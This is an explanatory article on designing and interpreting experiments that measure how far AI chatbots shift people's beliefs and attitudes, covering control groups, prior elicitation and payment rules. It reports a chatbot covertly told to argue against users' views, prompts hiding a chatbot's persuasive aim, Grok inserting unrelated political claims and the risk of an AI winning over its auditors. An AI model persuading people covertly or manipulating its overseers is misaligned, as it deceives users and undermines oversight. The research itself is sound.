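# Measuring AI persuasion with methods from information provision experiments

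## What information provision experiments are and how AI persuasion is tested

An information provision experiment is a randomised study that changes what people know and measures the effect on their beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Economists have increasingly used the method since 2010, for instance to test whether voters who learn the size of the national debt want the government to spend less. AI researchers now run similar experiments to measure how much a message written by an AI system, or a conversation with one, changes what people think. They face measurement problems that economists have worked on for years.

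### An example: guessing the national debt

Roth, Settele and Wohlfart (2022), in *Beliefs About Public Debt and the Demand for Government Spending*, asked Americans to estimate their government's debt as a percentage of gross domestic product, the value of everything the country produces in a year. Few people know this number, so the researchers first gave them a reference point, such as the ratio for 1970 (about 35 percent). The median guess for 2016 was 60 percent, while the true figure was about 105 percent. The researchers then showed the true figure to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and asked everyone the same questions about debt, public spending and taxes. Four weeks later, they resurveyed participants in one of their four experiments.

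The true figure is the treatment. The people who saw it are the treatment group, and those who did not are the control group. A respondent's guess at the start is their prior belief, and what they believe after receiving the information is their posterior belief. Beliefs are about what is true, so a researcher can check whether they are correct. An attitude is support for or opposition to something, such as wanting the government to cut its debt.

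Random assignment is what allows a conclusion about cause. Because chance alone decided who saw the figure, the two groups were alike on average in age, party and income, and also in ways that nobody measured. If their answers later differ, the reason is either the figure or the luck of the draw, and luck matters less as the sample grows. The average difference in an outcome between the two groups is the treatment effect:

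treatment effect = average outcome in the treatment group − average outcome in the control group

Roth and colleagues report most of their effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. On a bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the middle. Using this unit makes it possible to compare a five-point scale with a hundred-point one. People who saw the debt figure became about 0.21 standard deviations more supportive of cutting the debt. On a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 58th. Support for government spending fell by roughly 0.10 standard deviations, which Roth and colleagues put at a third of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Views on taxation hardly changed. At the four-week follow-up, the treatment group's beliefs about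 the ratio were still more accurate than the control group's.

Effects on yes-or-no outcomes are usually reported in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of 30, and asked them anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Of these men, 87 percent agreed, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in the room had agreed. The researchers told a random half the true number, then offered every man a choice between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. In the control group, 23 percent chose the app, and the share was 9 percentage points higher in the treatment group. That increase is more than a third of the control group's 23 percent, so switching from percentage points to proportions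 can make an effect sound several times larger.

### How the method spread in economics

Economic theory usually explains a person's choices by their preferences, constraints and beliefs. Researchers cannot cause a recession or alter the make-up of the immigrant population to see how people react, but they can change what people believe about such things. This is much of the appeal of information provision experiments. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, counted these experiments in a dozen leading economics journals and found strong growth over the decade after 2010. The applications they review include inflation expectations, tax compliance, the choice of a university subject and vaccination. One experiment, which gave information to tax-credit recipients, involved 43,000 people, and another tested the effect of social information on 75,000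 drivers.

Their review also sets out the field's standard practice, from the wording of belief questions to the size of the sample, and it is the main reference for methods that AI researchers can borrow. Some economists run these experiments to learn how information affects beliefs. Others randomly assign information to shift a belief, then measure how that belief affects spending, voting or job search. Most AI persuasion studies measure only the change in opinion.

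In economists' information provision experiments, attitudes usually move much less than beliefs do. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues describe, accurate figures on the income distribution made people 12 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had risen, but their policy preferences changed little. Most AI persuasion studies measure attitudes, which economists have learned to expect to move little.

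### The usual AI persuasion study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and 707 political issues. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiments used the following procedure, which later studies have largely kept.

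1. The participant reads a statement that takes a side on a policy and rates agreement with it from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues used three such items per issue and also asked people to explain their view in their own words.
2. Software assigns the participant at random to a persuasive chatbot or to a control group.
3. The researchers' written instructions to the chatbot, its prompt, name the position to argue for and often a strategy, such as presenting facts or telling stories. The participant and the chatbot exchange between 2 and 10 turns, a turn being one message and its reply. Conversations averaged 7 turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after the second turn without losing their fee.
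4. The participant rates the same statement again, answers some questions about the conversation and receives an explanation of the study.
5. The researchers compare the second ratings of the two groups.

For the last step they typically fit an equation of this form:

second rating = a + τ × treatment + b × first rating + error

Here "treatment" equals 1 for people who talked to the persuasive chatbot and 0 for the control group, so τ is the treatment effect in points on the 0–100 scale. The equation includes the first rating to make the estimate of τ more precise. People who start out in favour of a policy mostly end in favour of it, so accounting for their first rating reduces the unexplained variation in the final ratings.

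Studies depart from this template in ways that change what their results measure. In the 2025 experiments, some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of having a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic. The study also included human persuaders, among them world-champion debaters, as a further comparison.

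Other researchers have everyone talk to the persuasive chatbot and vary what people learn about it beforehand. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which randomly chosen participants first read a warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared people who saw no label, people who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and people who also read the chatbot's actual instructions. In both studies, the control group received no warning or label but still talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the control group's ratings rose by 12.6 points. This is a raw before-and-after change, not a treatment effect, because everyone in the study had the persuasive conversation. The experiment does measure the effect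 of disclosure. Reading the instructions lowered the final rating by 6.8 points relative to no label, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 4.4 to 9.2 points.

### Who runs these studies, and why

Most of the researchers work at universities, including Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford, MIT, Yale and Columbia. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, took part in both large British projects. AI developers have done related work, such as *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (2024) by Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic.

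AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* argues that safeguards should rest on evidence about what makes AI persuasive, even though AISI saw little sign at the time that anyone was using these systems for malicious persuasion at scale. By 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues could cite reports of political campaigns and covert influence operations using AI to hold two-way text conversations. They also list scams and disinformation among the risks, as well as the less familiar risk that an AI system with its own aims might win over its human auditors.

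Other researchers worry about the companies that control chatbots. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, take that episode as their starting point. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had a regulatory question. They collected their data in the week before 2 August 2026, when a European Union rule took effect that obliges chatbot providers to inform users that they are dealing with an AI, and they wanted to know whether such a notice does anything to persuasion. (It made practically no difference.)

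### How a chatbot differs from an economist's treatment

The economists' methods suit short, factual treatments. Haaland and colleagues recommend brief, neutral wording so that participants get few hints about what the researcher hopes to find. The information is true and usually comes from official statistics, published research or expert forecasts. If only one true figure exists, the general advice is to give the control group no information, because a second figure would deceive participants. Everyone in the treatment group usually reads the same thing. Some experiments tailor the figure to each participant's circumstances, but the researcher still knows what each person saw and can describe it in one line.

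A persuasive chatbot has almost none of these properties. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and the median conversation lasted 6 turns and 14 minutes, so a typical participant received well over 1,500 words. An average conversation contained about 37 fact-checkable claims. Respondents in the debt experiment learned one number, so if their views changed, the number is the obvious cause. After 37 claims, researchers cannot tell from the rating alone which claims mattered, or whether spending a quarter of an hour thinking about the issue contributed to the change.

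The chatbot is also visibly one-sided, since it argues for the same position throughout, but participants may not fully know its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, but the prompt instructed the chatbot not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. When people read those instructions beforehand, the shift fell to about half. A study therefore has to report what participants knew about the chatbot as well as what the chatbot wrote.

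Each participant receives different text because the chatbot responds to what that person writes. The researchers hold the prompt constant and measure the average effect of the conversations for a particular model and prompt. That effect may not carry over to another model or even to the next version of the same one.

Some of what the chatbot writes is false. In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the AI's claims scored above 50 on a 0–100 accuracy scale, but the share was 62 percent for one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o when the prompt called for facts and evidence. A respondent who moves towards the true debt figure has become better informed, but because chatbot claims can be false, a participant who moves 10 points towards a chatbot's position on housing policy may have become better or worse informed, and the rating doesn't show which. Policy attitudes also have no correct value. Economists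 often report a learning rate, which is the share of the gap between a person's prior belief and the stated figure that the information closes. To compute one for a chatbot, researchers must also ask participants about a numerical quantity.

### What a before-and-after shift leaves open

To interpret the 12.6-point rise that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured, a reader needs to know how much the ratings would have changed without the persuasion. Answers can change simply because a survey asks the same question twice. Haaland and colleagues note that even people who receive no information may revise their estimates towards the truth, because they thought harder the second time or mistyped their first answer.

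It is harder to establish that participants' answers are sincere. After ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for one side, many participants can guess which way the researchers expect their views to move, and some may answer accordingly. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect.

A rating taken minutes after a conversation also doesn't measure whether the effect lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again, mostly about ten months later, an AI effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

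The 12.6 points are an average over 509 British adults on Prolific, and could combine large shifts among some people with none among others. The participants discussed issues that the researchers had picked because earlier chatbots had changed people's opinions on them. The average would probably be smaller on a random set of issues.

Finally, participants in these studies are paid to have the conversation. To test persuasion without steering people to the topic, Velez and colleagues secretly instructed a general-purpose chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. A single openly persuasive chat inside a survey moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

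## Choosing what the AI message is compared with

The size of a treatment effect depends on the comparison group as much as on the message. Suppose people rate a policy 62 on average after talking to a persuasive chatbot. In the invented figures below, the effect ranges from 4 to 20 points, depending on which group they are compared with.

| Comparison group | Average final rating | Effect | Question the effect answers |
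|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 12 | What does the conversation do, compared with leaving people alone? |
| AI chat on an unrelated topic | 51 | 11 | What does a persuasive chat about the policy do, compared with any chat? |
| Neutral AI chat on the policy | 54 | 8 | What does persuasion add to discussion? |
| Human persuader | 57 | 5 | Does the AI persuade better than this person? |
| Static AI-written text | 58 | 4 | Does a conversation persuade better than a page? |
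| AI arguing the other side | 42 | 20 | How far apart do the two AIs leave people? |

### No message, and the problem of priming

A passive control group gets no message. This suits a campaign or regulator that wants to know the effect of receiving the message instead of nothing, which Haaland and colleagues count among the design's advantages. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion against people who had no persuasive conversation and found an average effect of 9.4 points across the conditions they tested.

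The drawback is that the effect then includes any change that comes from just thinking about the policy for several minutes. Part of it may be priming, the effect of merely bringing a topic to mind. Someone who has just spent ten minutes on rents may rate a housing policy as more urgent without having learned anything about it.

One remedy is to measure prior beliefs in every group, so that the control group also thinks about the topic. In the debt experiment, everyone first estimated the debt, so merely thinking about it can't explain why the people who then saw the true figure answered later questions differently.

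Researchers can also use priors to check whether people learned. If they did, people whose guesses were far from the truth should move further than those who were nearly right, and people who guessed too high should move in the opposite direction from those who guessed too low. There is no reason to expect either pattern from priming. Haaland and colleagues give the example of telling people their position in the income distribution, which some overestimate and others underestimate.

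Both uses of priors work less well for chatbots. Answering a prior question takes seconds while a conversation takes many minutes, so asking everyone the question doesn't equalise how long they think about the topic. The check for learning is also weaker on an attitude scale, because opponents of a policy have more room to move towards it than supporters do. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial support and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this gap may partly reflect people who already agreed having less room to move.

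The other remedy is an active control group, which gets different information. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues describe, respondents saw different expert forecasts of the likelihood of a recession. Everyone read a forecast, thought about recessions and perhaps felt corrected, so any later difference between the groups comes from the number in the forecast. This design also shifts the beliefs of people whose priors were accurate. When the control group is passive, people with accurate priors have little to learn from the treatment, so the results come mostly from people with large misperceptions. But a design with an active control group doesn't measure the effect of a forecast compared with no forecast.

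### A second AI arguing the other side

For chatbots, the nearest equivalent of a second forecast is a second AI told to argue the opposite side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

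Both groups discuss the same election with an equally one-sided AI. Priming, effort and the novelty of the chat should affect both groups about equally, so the groups differ mainly in which side the AI argues for.

However, the gap between the groups is the sum of two shifts. In the table above, one AI raises the rating from 50 to 62 and the other lowers it from 50 to 42. Reading the 20-point gap as the effect of the first AI alone overstates that effect by two thirds. Readers should therefore check whether a published figure is the gap between the two groups or the change within one of them. The design also does not remove experimenter demand effects. The two groups will probably guess that the researcher expects opposite answers, so participants who answer to please the researcher push the averages further apart.

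### A chat on an unrelated topic

In the 2026 experiments, both the treatment and control groups rated the policy, chatted with GPT-4o, and rated the policy again. Comparing the groups removes any effect these activities have on the ratings, including any change of mood from chatting with an AI. Having both groups chat probably also makes dropouts more alike across the groups, since people who dislike typing to a chatbot can leave either one. But the control group didn't discuss the policy, so the measured effect still combines persuasion with priming and the participants' own thinking.

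Velez and colleagues compared their single persuasive chat with an off-topic conversation. In the eight-week test of covert persuasion, they compared the secretly instructed chatbot with the same chatbot left unmodified. People in both groups could ask an AI about the economy, and an ordinary chatbot's answers may themselves influence opinions on basic income. The comparison subtracts that influence and measures how much extra influence a company would gain by tampering with its product, which may be little even if chatbots in general affect opinion a great deal.

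### A neutral chat on the same topic

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, argues for a control group that discusses the same issue with a chatbot that doesn't try to persuade. If the control group chats about something else, Walter argues, the measured effect mixes the effect of persuasion with the effect of thinking the issue through. If both groups discuss the issue for the same length of time, only the persuasive content should differ.

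It is hard to make a control chatbot neutral. Walter's first experiment tested an AI that tried to moderate opinions on US support for Ukraine. The control chatbot was instructed to make participants "feel validated in their opinions" and to supply facts that backed those opinions, so it was persuading people to keep the views they had. If an open discussion alone would have moderated some participants' views, the control chatbot worked against that, and the comparison overstates what persuasion adds to discussion.

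Using a chatbot that just provides facts as the control causes the opposite problem. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which one version of the AI had no instruction to persuade but could offer relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief fell by 11.6 points with this version. The estimated difference from the version told to persuade was 0.55 points, with a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −3.7 to 4.9. With the fact-giving version as the control, the estimated persuasive effect would have been about zero, even though both versions changed people's minds substantially.

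A better candidate is a chatbot that asks participants about their reasons but offers no facts or arguments. Researchers can check the transcripts to see whether it did so. Explaining their reasons may still make participants more confident in them, so it helps to add a second control group that chats about an unrelated topic. The difference between the two control groups, 3 points in the invented example, then shows the effect of discussing the topic without new facts or arguments.

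### A static text

A researcher can test whether conversation matters by giving the comparison group a written message to read. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues did this twice, each time with a 200-word AI-written text. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading GPT-4o's text, which made the conversation 41 percent more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. These figures imply that the texts moved people about 7 points and the conversations about 10.

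The comparison used the same model in both conditions but did not match the amount of material. A person can read 200 words in about a minute, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The 3-point advantage therefore includes the effects of extra time and extra claims, as well as the AI's ability to answer a participant's objections. The amount of material probably accounts for some of the advantage, since each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion when Hackenburg and colleagues compared their prompting strategies. To isolate the effect of interaction, a researcher could have the comparison group read the transcript of somebody else's conversation, which would match the length and the number of claims.

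Most of the 2025 results compare one persuasive AI with another. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers collected more than 91,000 persuasive conversations and randomly varied which model a participant met and how it argued. Prompting the model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for prompting it just to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the conversation to the participant's data added only 0.43 points. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.59 points more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

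Differences of this kind don't depend on the control group. If A and B are the average final ratings under two persuasive treatments and C is the control group's average, then

(A − C) − (B − C) = A − B

The percentage difference between two effects depends on the control group. In the invented example, the conversation moves people 12 points and the text 8 points relative to no message, so the conversation is 50 percent more persuasive. Relative to the neutral chat on the policy, the effects are 8 and 4 points, and the conversation is 100 percent more persuasive. The gap is 4 points in both cases. Researchers comparing two studies with different control groups should therefore look at the gaps in points before the percentages.

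### A human persuader

A human comparison is useful for judging what changes if AI takes over work that people do now. The answer depends on which people. In the three attitude studies of their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues matched participants live with either an AI or a human persuader and measured opinions on 10 British policy questions. The human groups were:

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against off-topic chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
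|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers gave the skilled groups good reasons to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Their pay for each conversation rose the closer they came to the AI's results, and the best persuader won £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

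Forty-three debaters then returned for coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, a change that could be due to chance. (The 4.1-point lead comes from a separate analysis, which put the lead over the same group before coaching at 6.0.)

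Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI, so reactions to a label can't explain the AI's lead. The length and speed of its replies can explain it, since the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a restricted AI that wrote about 55 words per message and took about 92 seconds. This AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

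This test shows that the AI's advantage depended on how much it wrote and how fast, but it doesn't show which mattered more because both changed together. The restriction also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI while making fewer than half as many claims, about five per conversation based on the reported increase after coaching.

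### When everyone has the same arguments

Walter ran a second, smaller experiment in August 2025 and came to a different conclusion. American adults answered on a seven-point scale whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year. Walter left out people who had chosen the midpoint and tried to move the others towards it. Some talked to GPT-4o, some to another participant with the opposite opinion, and some read a text. The human persuaders could earn a $1 bonus for changing their partner's opinion. All three treatments drew on the same list of ten arguments, five for each side.

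Average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.24 scale points among people who read the text, 0.14 among those who talked to the AI and 0.10 among those who talked to a person. None of the differences between the groups' final positions was statistically significant. Walter concludes that AI performs on par with incentivised humans and static text.

The experiment had no untreated group, so the three falls are before-and-after changes, and part of each may not be due to persuasion. For example, people who first answered 7 can only change their answer to a lower one, so careless second answers alone would bring the average closer to the middle. This drift should be similar in all three groups, so it shouldn't distort the comparisons between them.

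Those comparisons are imprecise because Walter had only about 280 people per group. The 2026 experiments had about 1,000 conversations for most types of human persuader and several thousand for the AI, which gave them a better chance of detecting a real difference. In Walter's data, the AI's estimated advantage over the human persuaders was 0.05 scale points, and the standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.22. In the 2026 experiments, the AI moved people 2.7 times as far as randomly recruited Prolific workers did. The same ratio in Walter's data would be an advantage of about 0.17 points, which is inside the interval, so Walter's experiment was too small to rule out a large AI advantage over ordinary people.

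Sample size doesn't explain the result for text so easily. If conversation had been 41 percent more persuasive than text, as in the 2025 experiments, the AI would have beaten the text by about 0.10 points. Instead the text was ahead by 0.10, with an interval from about 0.07 in the AI's favour to 0.27 in the text's favour. The design probably matters more. Walter's readers received the whole list of more than 500 words, while Hackenburg and colleagues' readers received 200 words. The typical AI conversation used four of the ten arguments, and the typical human conversation used two. The groups that received more of the list changed their views more, which is consistent with the link between information and persuasion in the larger experiments.

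However, in Walter's own data, each additional argument in the AI conversations was associated with about 0.10 scale points less movement. This is only a correlation, and the chatbot may have kept arguing with the people who were hardest to convince.

Using the same arguments in every condition also means that the comparison tests how well each format delivers a fixed case. This removes much of the AI's opportunity to persuade more people by finding more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues let each persuader bring their own material, so their comparison measures the whole capability that a campaign would buy.

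The studies also differed in their AI models, tasks and outcome measures. Walter used only GPT-4o and told it to move people to the midpoint on a single, heavily contested issue. The 2026 experiments used six models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and told them to argue for one side. They also averaged three ratings on a 0–100 scale, which can detect small shifts that a single seven-point question misses.

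Prolific's rules required Walter to tell people in advance if they were going to talk to a human. Before any conversation began, this group rated people with opposing views at 57 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 48 in the other two groups. Their ratings of immigration policy hadn't changed, but Walter's human treatment still included the expectation of meeting a person. Hackenburg and colleagues kept this expectation out of their treatment by not identifying the partner.

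## Asking what people believe before and after the message

In most of the experiments described so far, participants rated the same statement before and after the message. In a randomised comparison, the two groups' final ratings are enough to estimate a treatment effect. The first rating makes that estimate more precise and shows which participants changed their ratings and in which direction, but it may also influence later answers.

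### What the first answer adds

In some experiments on attitudes to immigration, researchers tell Americans that immigrants make up 12 percent of the population. Haaland and colleagues point out that researchers who haven't asked for an estimate beforehand can't say whether this figure should raise or lower a person's belief. Suppose half the participants guess 4 percent, half guess 20 percent, and everyone says 12 percent after reading the figure. Each person's estimate has moved by 8 percentage points, but comparing averages shows no effect because the average is 12 percent both before and after.

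Researchers can also use the first answer to decide what the AI should argue. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid". The AI argued for the statement if the rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise, so every participant had room to move towards the AI's side.

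It also creates some apparent persuasion that the AI didn't cause. Some people who answer 80 would usually say 70 and happened to give a higher answer than usual the first time. Their second answer tends to be lower, which is called regression to the mean, and here a lower answer counts as persuasion. Researchers can correct for this with a control group that has an off-topic chat. Moore and colleagues had such a group, but their reported sample sizes imply that it contained only nine people.

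The gain in precision depends on how closely the first and second ratings are related. If r is the correlation between them, adjusting for the first rating shrinks the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimated effect, roughly as follows:

standard error with first rating = standard error without it × √(1 − r²)

In a study with 500 people per group and ratings with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the treatment effect is about 1.6 points without the first rating. Adjusting for a first rating that has a correlation of 0.8 with the second reduces the standard error to about 0.95 points. A study without the first rating would need nearly three times as many people to reach the same precision. The gain is smaller when the message moves some people a lot and others very little, because the first rating then predicts the second less well.

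### Does asking first change the result?

Asking participants the same question twice makes the study's purpose easier to guess, which could strengthen experimenter demand effects and exaggerate the result. Consistency bias, the wish to repeat one's first answer, has the opposite effect. Someone who first rated their support at 30 may be reluctant to report 55 a quarter of an hour later.

The available evidence suggests that asking for beliefs before a short treatment does little to bias the estimated effect. Haaland and colleagues report that Roth and Wohlfart (2020), who gave people forecasts about the risk of a recession, found no significant effect of asking for priors on the average learning rate. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2020) studied survey experiments on political attitudes and found little evidence that asking first biased the estimated treatment effects. They also found that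 it made those effects easier to detect. However, both results concern the net effect of asking. If the wish to please and the wish to be consistent were equally strong, they would cancel out, and the treatment effect would look the same with or without the first question.

Chatbot studies also use the first answer to tailor the treatment, which ordinary surveys don't do. In the conspiracy experiments described below, the researchers' software put the participant's rating of their belief in the theory and their written reasons into the AI's instructions, so the AI could respond to those reasons. Removing those questions would change the treatment as well as the measurement.

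If the AI doesn't need participants' first ratings, researchers can test whether asking for them biases the results by randomly letting half of the participants skip that question. If the chatbot's measured effect is 14 points among people who skipped it and 12 among people who answered it, asking first reduced the measured effect by 2 points. Detecting such a small difference takes a large sample, so this test makes more sense in a large project.

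Several cheaper precautions are available:

- **Change the question.** Haaland and colleagues suggest asking in a different format afterwards, or asking about a related outcome. This makes it harder to repeat the first answer and less confusing for control participants, who may wonder why they are seeing the same question twice. The cost is that the researcher can no longer subtract one answer from the other.
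- **Put other questions in between.** In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an experiment with a manipulative chatbot, participants rated their beliefs and their confidence in them, then answered questions about their use of AI and their attitudes to it before the conversation began. The purpose was to make the first ratings less prominent in their minds.
- **Ask again weeks later,** when people are less likely to remember what they said.

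Asking people afterwards how much they changed their minds is a poor substitute for a rating taken before the message. People may use the question to express how they feel about the topic, a problem known as response substitution. Moore and colleagues note that counterfactual questions reduce this bias. Here, a counterfactual question would ask participants what they would have thought without the conversation.

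### Four ways to ask the same question

Suppose a chatbot argues that the United States has fewer immigrants than most people think. The researcher could ask about that belief in any of these forms:

| Format | Question | What the answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal scale | "Is the share of immigrants in the US population very low, low, medium, high or very high?" | A quick impression |
| Point estimate | "Out of every 100 people in the United States, how many are immigrants?" | A number to compare with the true one |
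| Probabilities | "How likely is it that the share is below 10 percent, between 10 and 20 percent, or above 20 percent? Your answers must add up to 100." | A number and the person's uncertainty about it |
| Open answer | "What comes to mind when you think about how many immigrants live in the United States?" | The considerations that a person thinks of unprompted |

Verbal scales are the easiest to answer, but their answers are the hardest to compare across people. Two people may both believe that a share is 20 percent, yet one calls it "high" and the other "medium". Haaland and colleagues cite research on the Iraq war showing that such differences can follow party lines. After reading that the true figure is 12 percent, a person who answered "medium" might reasonably revise their belief up or down.

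With a point estimate, the researcher knows which way an accurate message should move each person. But it is unclear what people report when they are unsure. Some may give the value they think most likely, and others the middle of the range they consider possible. Changes in the question's wording can also alter the number people give.

Asking for probabilities solves this problem. Someone might give a 20 percent chance that the share is below 10 percent, a 50 percent chance that it is 10 to 20 percent, and a 30 percent chance that it is 20 to 40 percent. Using the middle of each range gives an average belief of 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 30 = 17.5 percent. A persuasive message could leave that average unchanged while making the person much more certain. But many people find probabilities difficult, and their answers depend on how the researcher divides the ranges. The questions also take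 longer, so more participants may give up. Visual aids have made these questions workable even with people who have little schooling.

Open-ended questions avoid suggesting answers to people, and researchers can use the responses to check whether numerical answers mean what they seem to mean. But someone has to code the responses, and what comes to mind isn't always what a person believes.

The 0–100 scales in AI persuasion studies can look more precise than they are. When people rate their agreement with a policy, two people with the same view may answer 60 and 75, just as they might choose different labels on a verbal scale. The scale in the conspiracy experiments is closer to a probability, since people rate their confidence that a statement is true, from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true").

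After a chatbot mentions 12 percent, a participant may give a number near 12 simply because it is fresh in their mind. Haaland and colleagues recommend measuring at least some beliefs on a different scale from the one in the message, and including verbal questions, which are immune to this kind of anchoring. Asking the same thing in several formats also helps researchers correct for careless answers, because random slips in one answer are unlikely to recur in another. However, each extra question makes the survey more tiring.

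### Separating a firm belief from a guess

Two participants estimate that immigrants make up 30 percent of the population. One is certain, and the other picked a number to get to the next page. Asking participants how sure they are helps researchers distinguish a firm misperception from a guess.

This changes the meaning of a treatment effect. If both participants say 12 percent after talking to a chatbot, each has moved by 18 points, but the chatbot filled a gap in knowledge for the one who was guessing and overturned a belief for the one who was certain. Reporting only the 18 points hides this difference.

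On standard accounts of rational learning, people who are less sure of their prior should move further towards new information. Researchers can use the confidence question to check whether less confident participants moved further. The check is only suggestive, because confident participants may also differ from the others in education, interest in politics or trust in experts.

A confidence question is especially useful for answers in the middle of a scale. An answer of 50 on the conspiracy scale, labelled "uncertain", could come from someone who has weighed the evidence and found it balanced, or from someone who has never thought about it.

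### Paying for correct answers

People sometimes give a wrong answer on purpose or because they put in little effort. A Democrat may report low unemployment under a Democratic president because it feels good to say so. Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to report what they actually believe.

The simplest rule pays a fixed sum for an answer that is correct or close enough. People understand it easily, but it rewards them for naming the value they consider most likely, so the researcher learns nothing about their uncertainty or the other values they consider possible.

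Paying people for honest probabilities takes more care, because some payment rules reward exaggeration. For example, a rule might pay 1p for each percentage point a person put on the outcome that turns out to be true. Someone who believes a statement has a 70 percent chance of being true would then expect to earn 58p by answering 70 percent, but 70p by answering 100 percent.

The quadratic scoring rule fixes this by penalising the square of the error. If q is the stated probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, a version with a maximum of £1 pays

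£1 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the statement is true, and £1 × (1 − q²) if it is false.

For the person who believes the chance is 70 percent, the payments are:

| Stated probability | Payment if true | Payment if false | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75p | 75p | 75p |
| 60% | 84p | 64p | 78p |
| 70% | 91p | 51p | 79p |
| 90% | 99p | 19p | 75p |
| 100% | 100p | 0p | 70p |

Someone who believes a statement is 70 percent likely to be true earns the most on average by saying so. But saying 60 percent would lose them only a penny on average, so the rule does little to discourage small distortions. The rule also relies on people caring only about their average winnings. Someone who dislikes risk might say 50 percent to guarantee 75p. The binarised scoring rule avoids this problem by turning the payment into a chance of winning a fixed prize. An honest answer of 70 percent would then give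 a 91 percent chance of winning £1 if the statement is true and a 51 percent chance if it is false.

Explaining such rules in full can make answers less truthful. In an experiment that Haaland and colleagues describe, people reported more truthfully when they received no details of how the payment worked. Haaland and colleagues therefore recommend telling participants only that honest answers are in their interest, and offering the mathematics to anyone who wants it.

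The evidence that paying people for correct answers changes what they say comes mainly from politics. Haaland and colleagues cite studies in which payment narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on the unemployment rate, and moderately reduced party differences on climate change, immigration and firearms. It had only small effects on people's tendency to endorse political rumours, and none on party differences in beliefs about the coronavirus pandemic. Outside politics, it mostly made little difference. Payment can also lead people to look up the answer. In one study it had much the same effect as a prompt to google the answer, and participants in an AI experiment could just as easily consult another chatbot.

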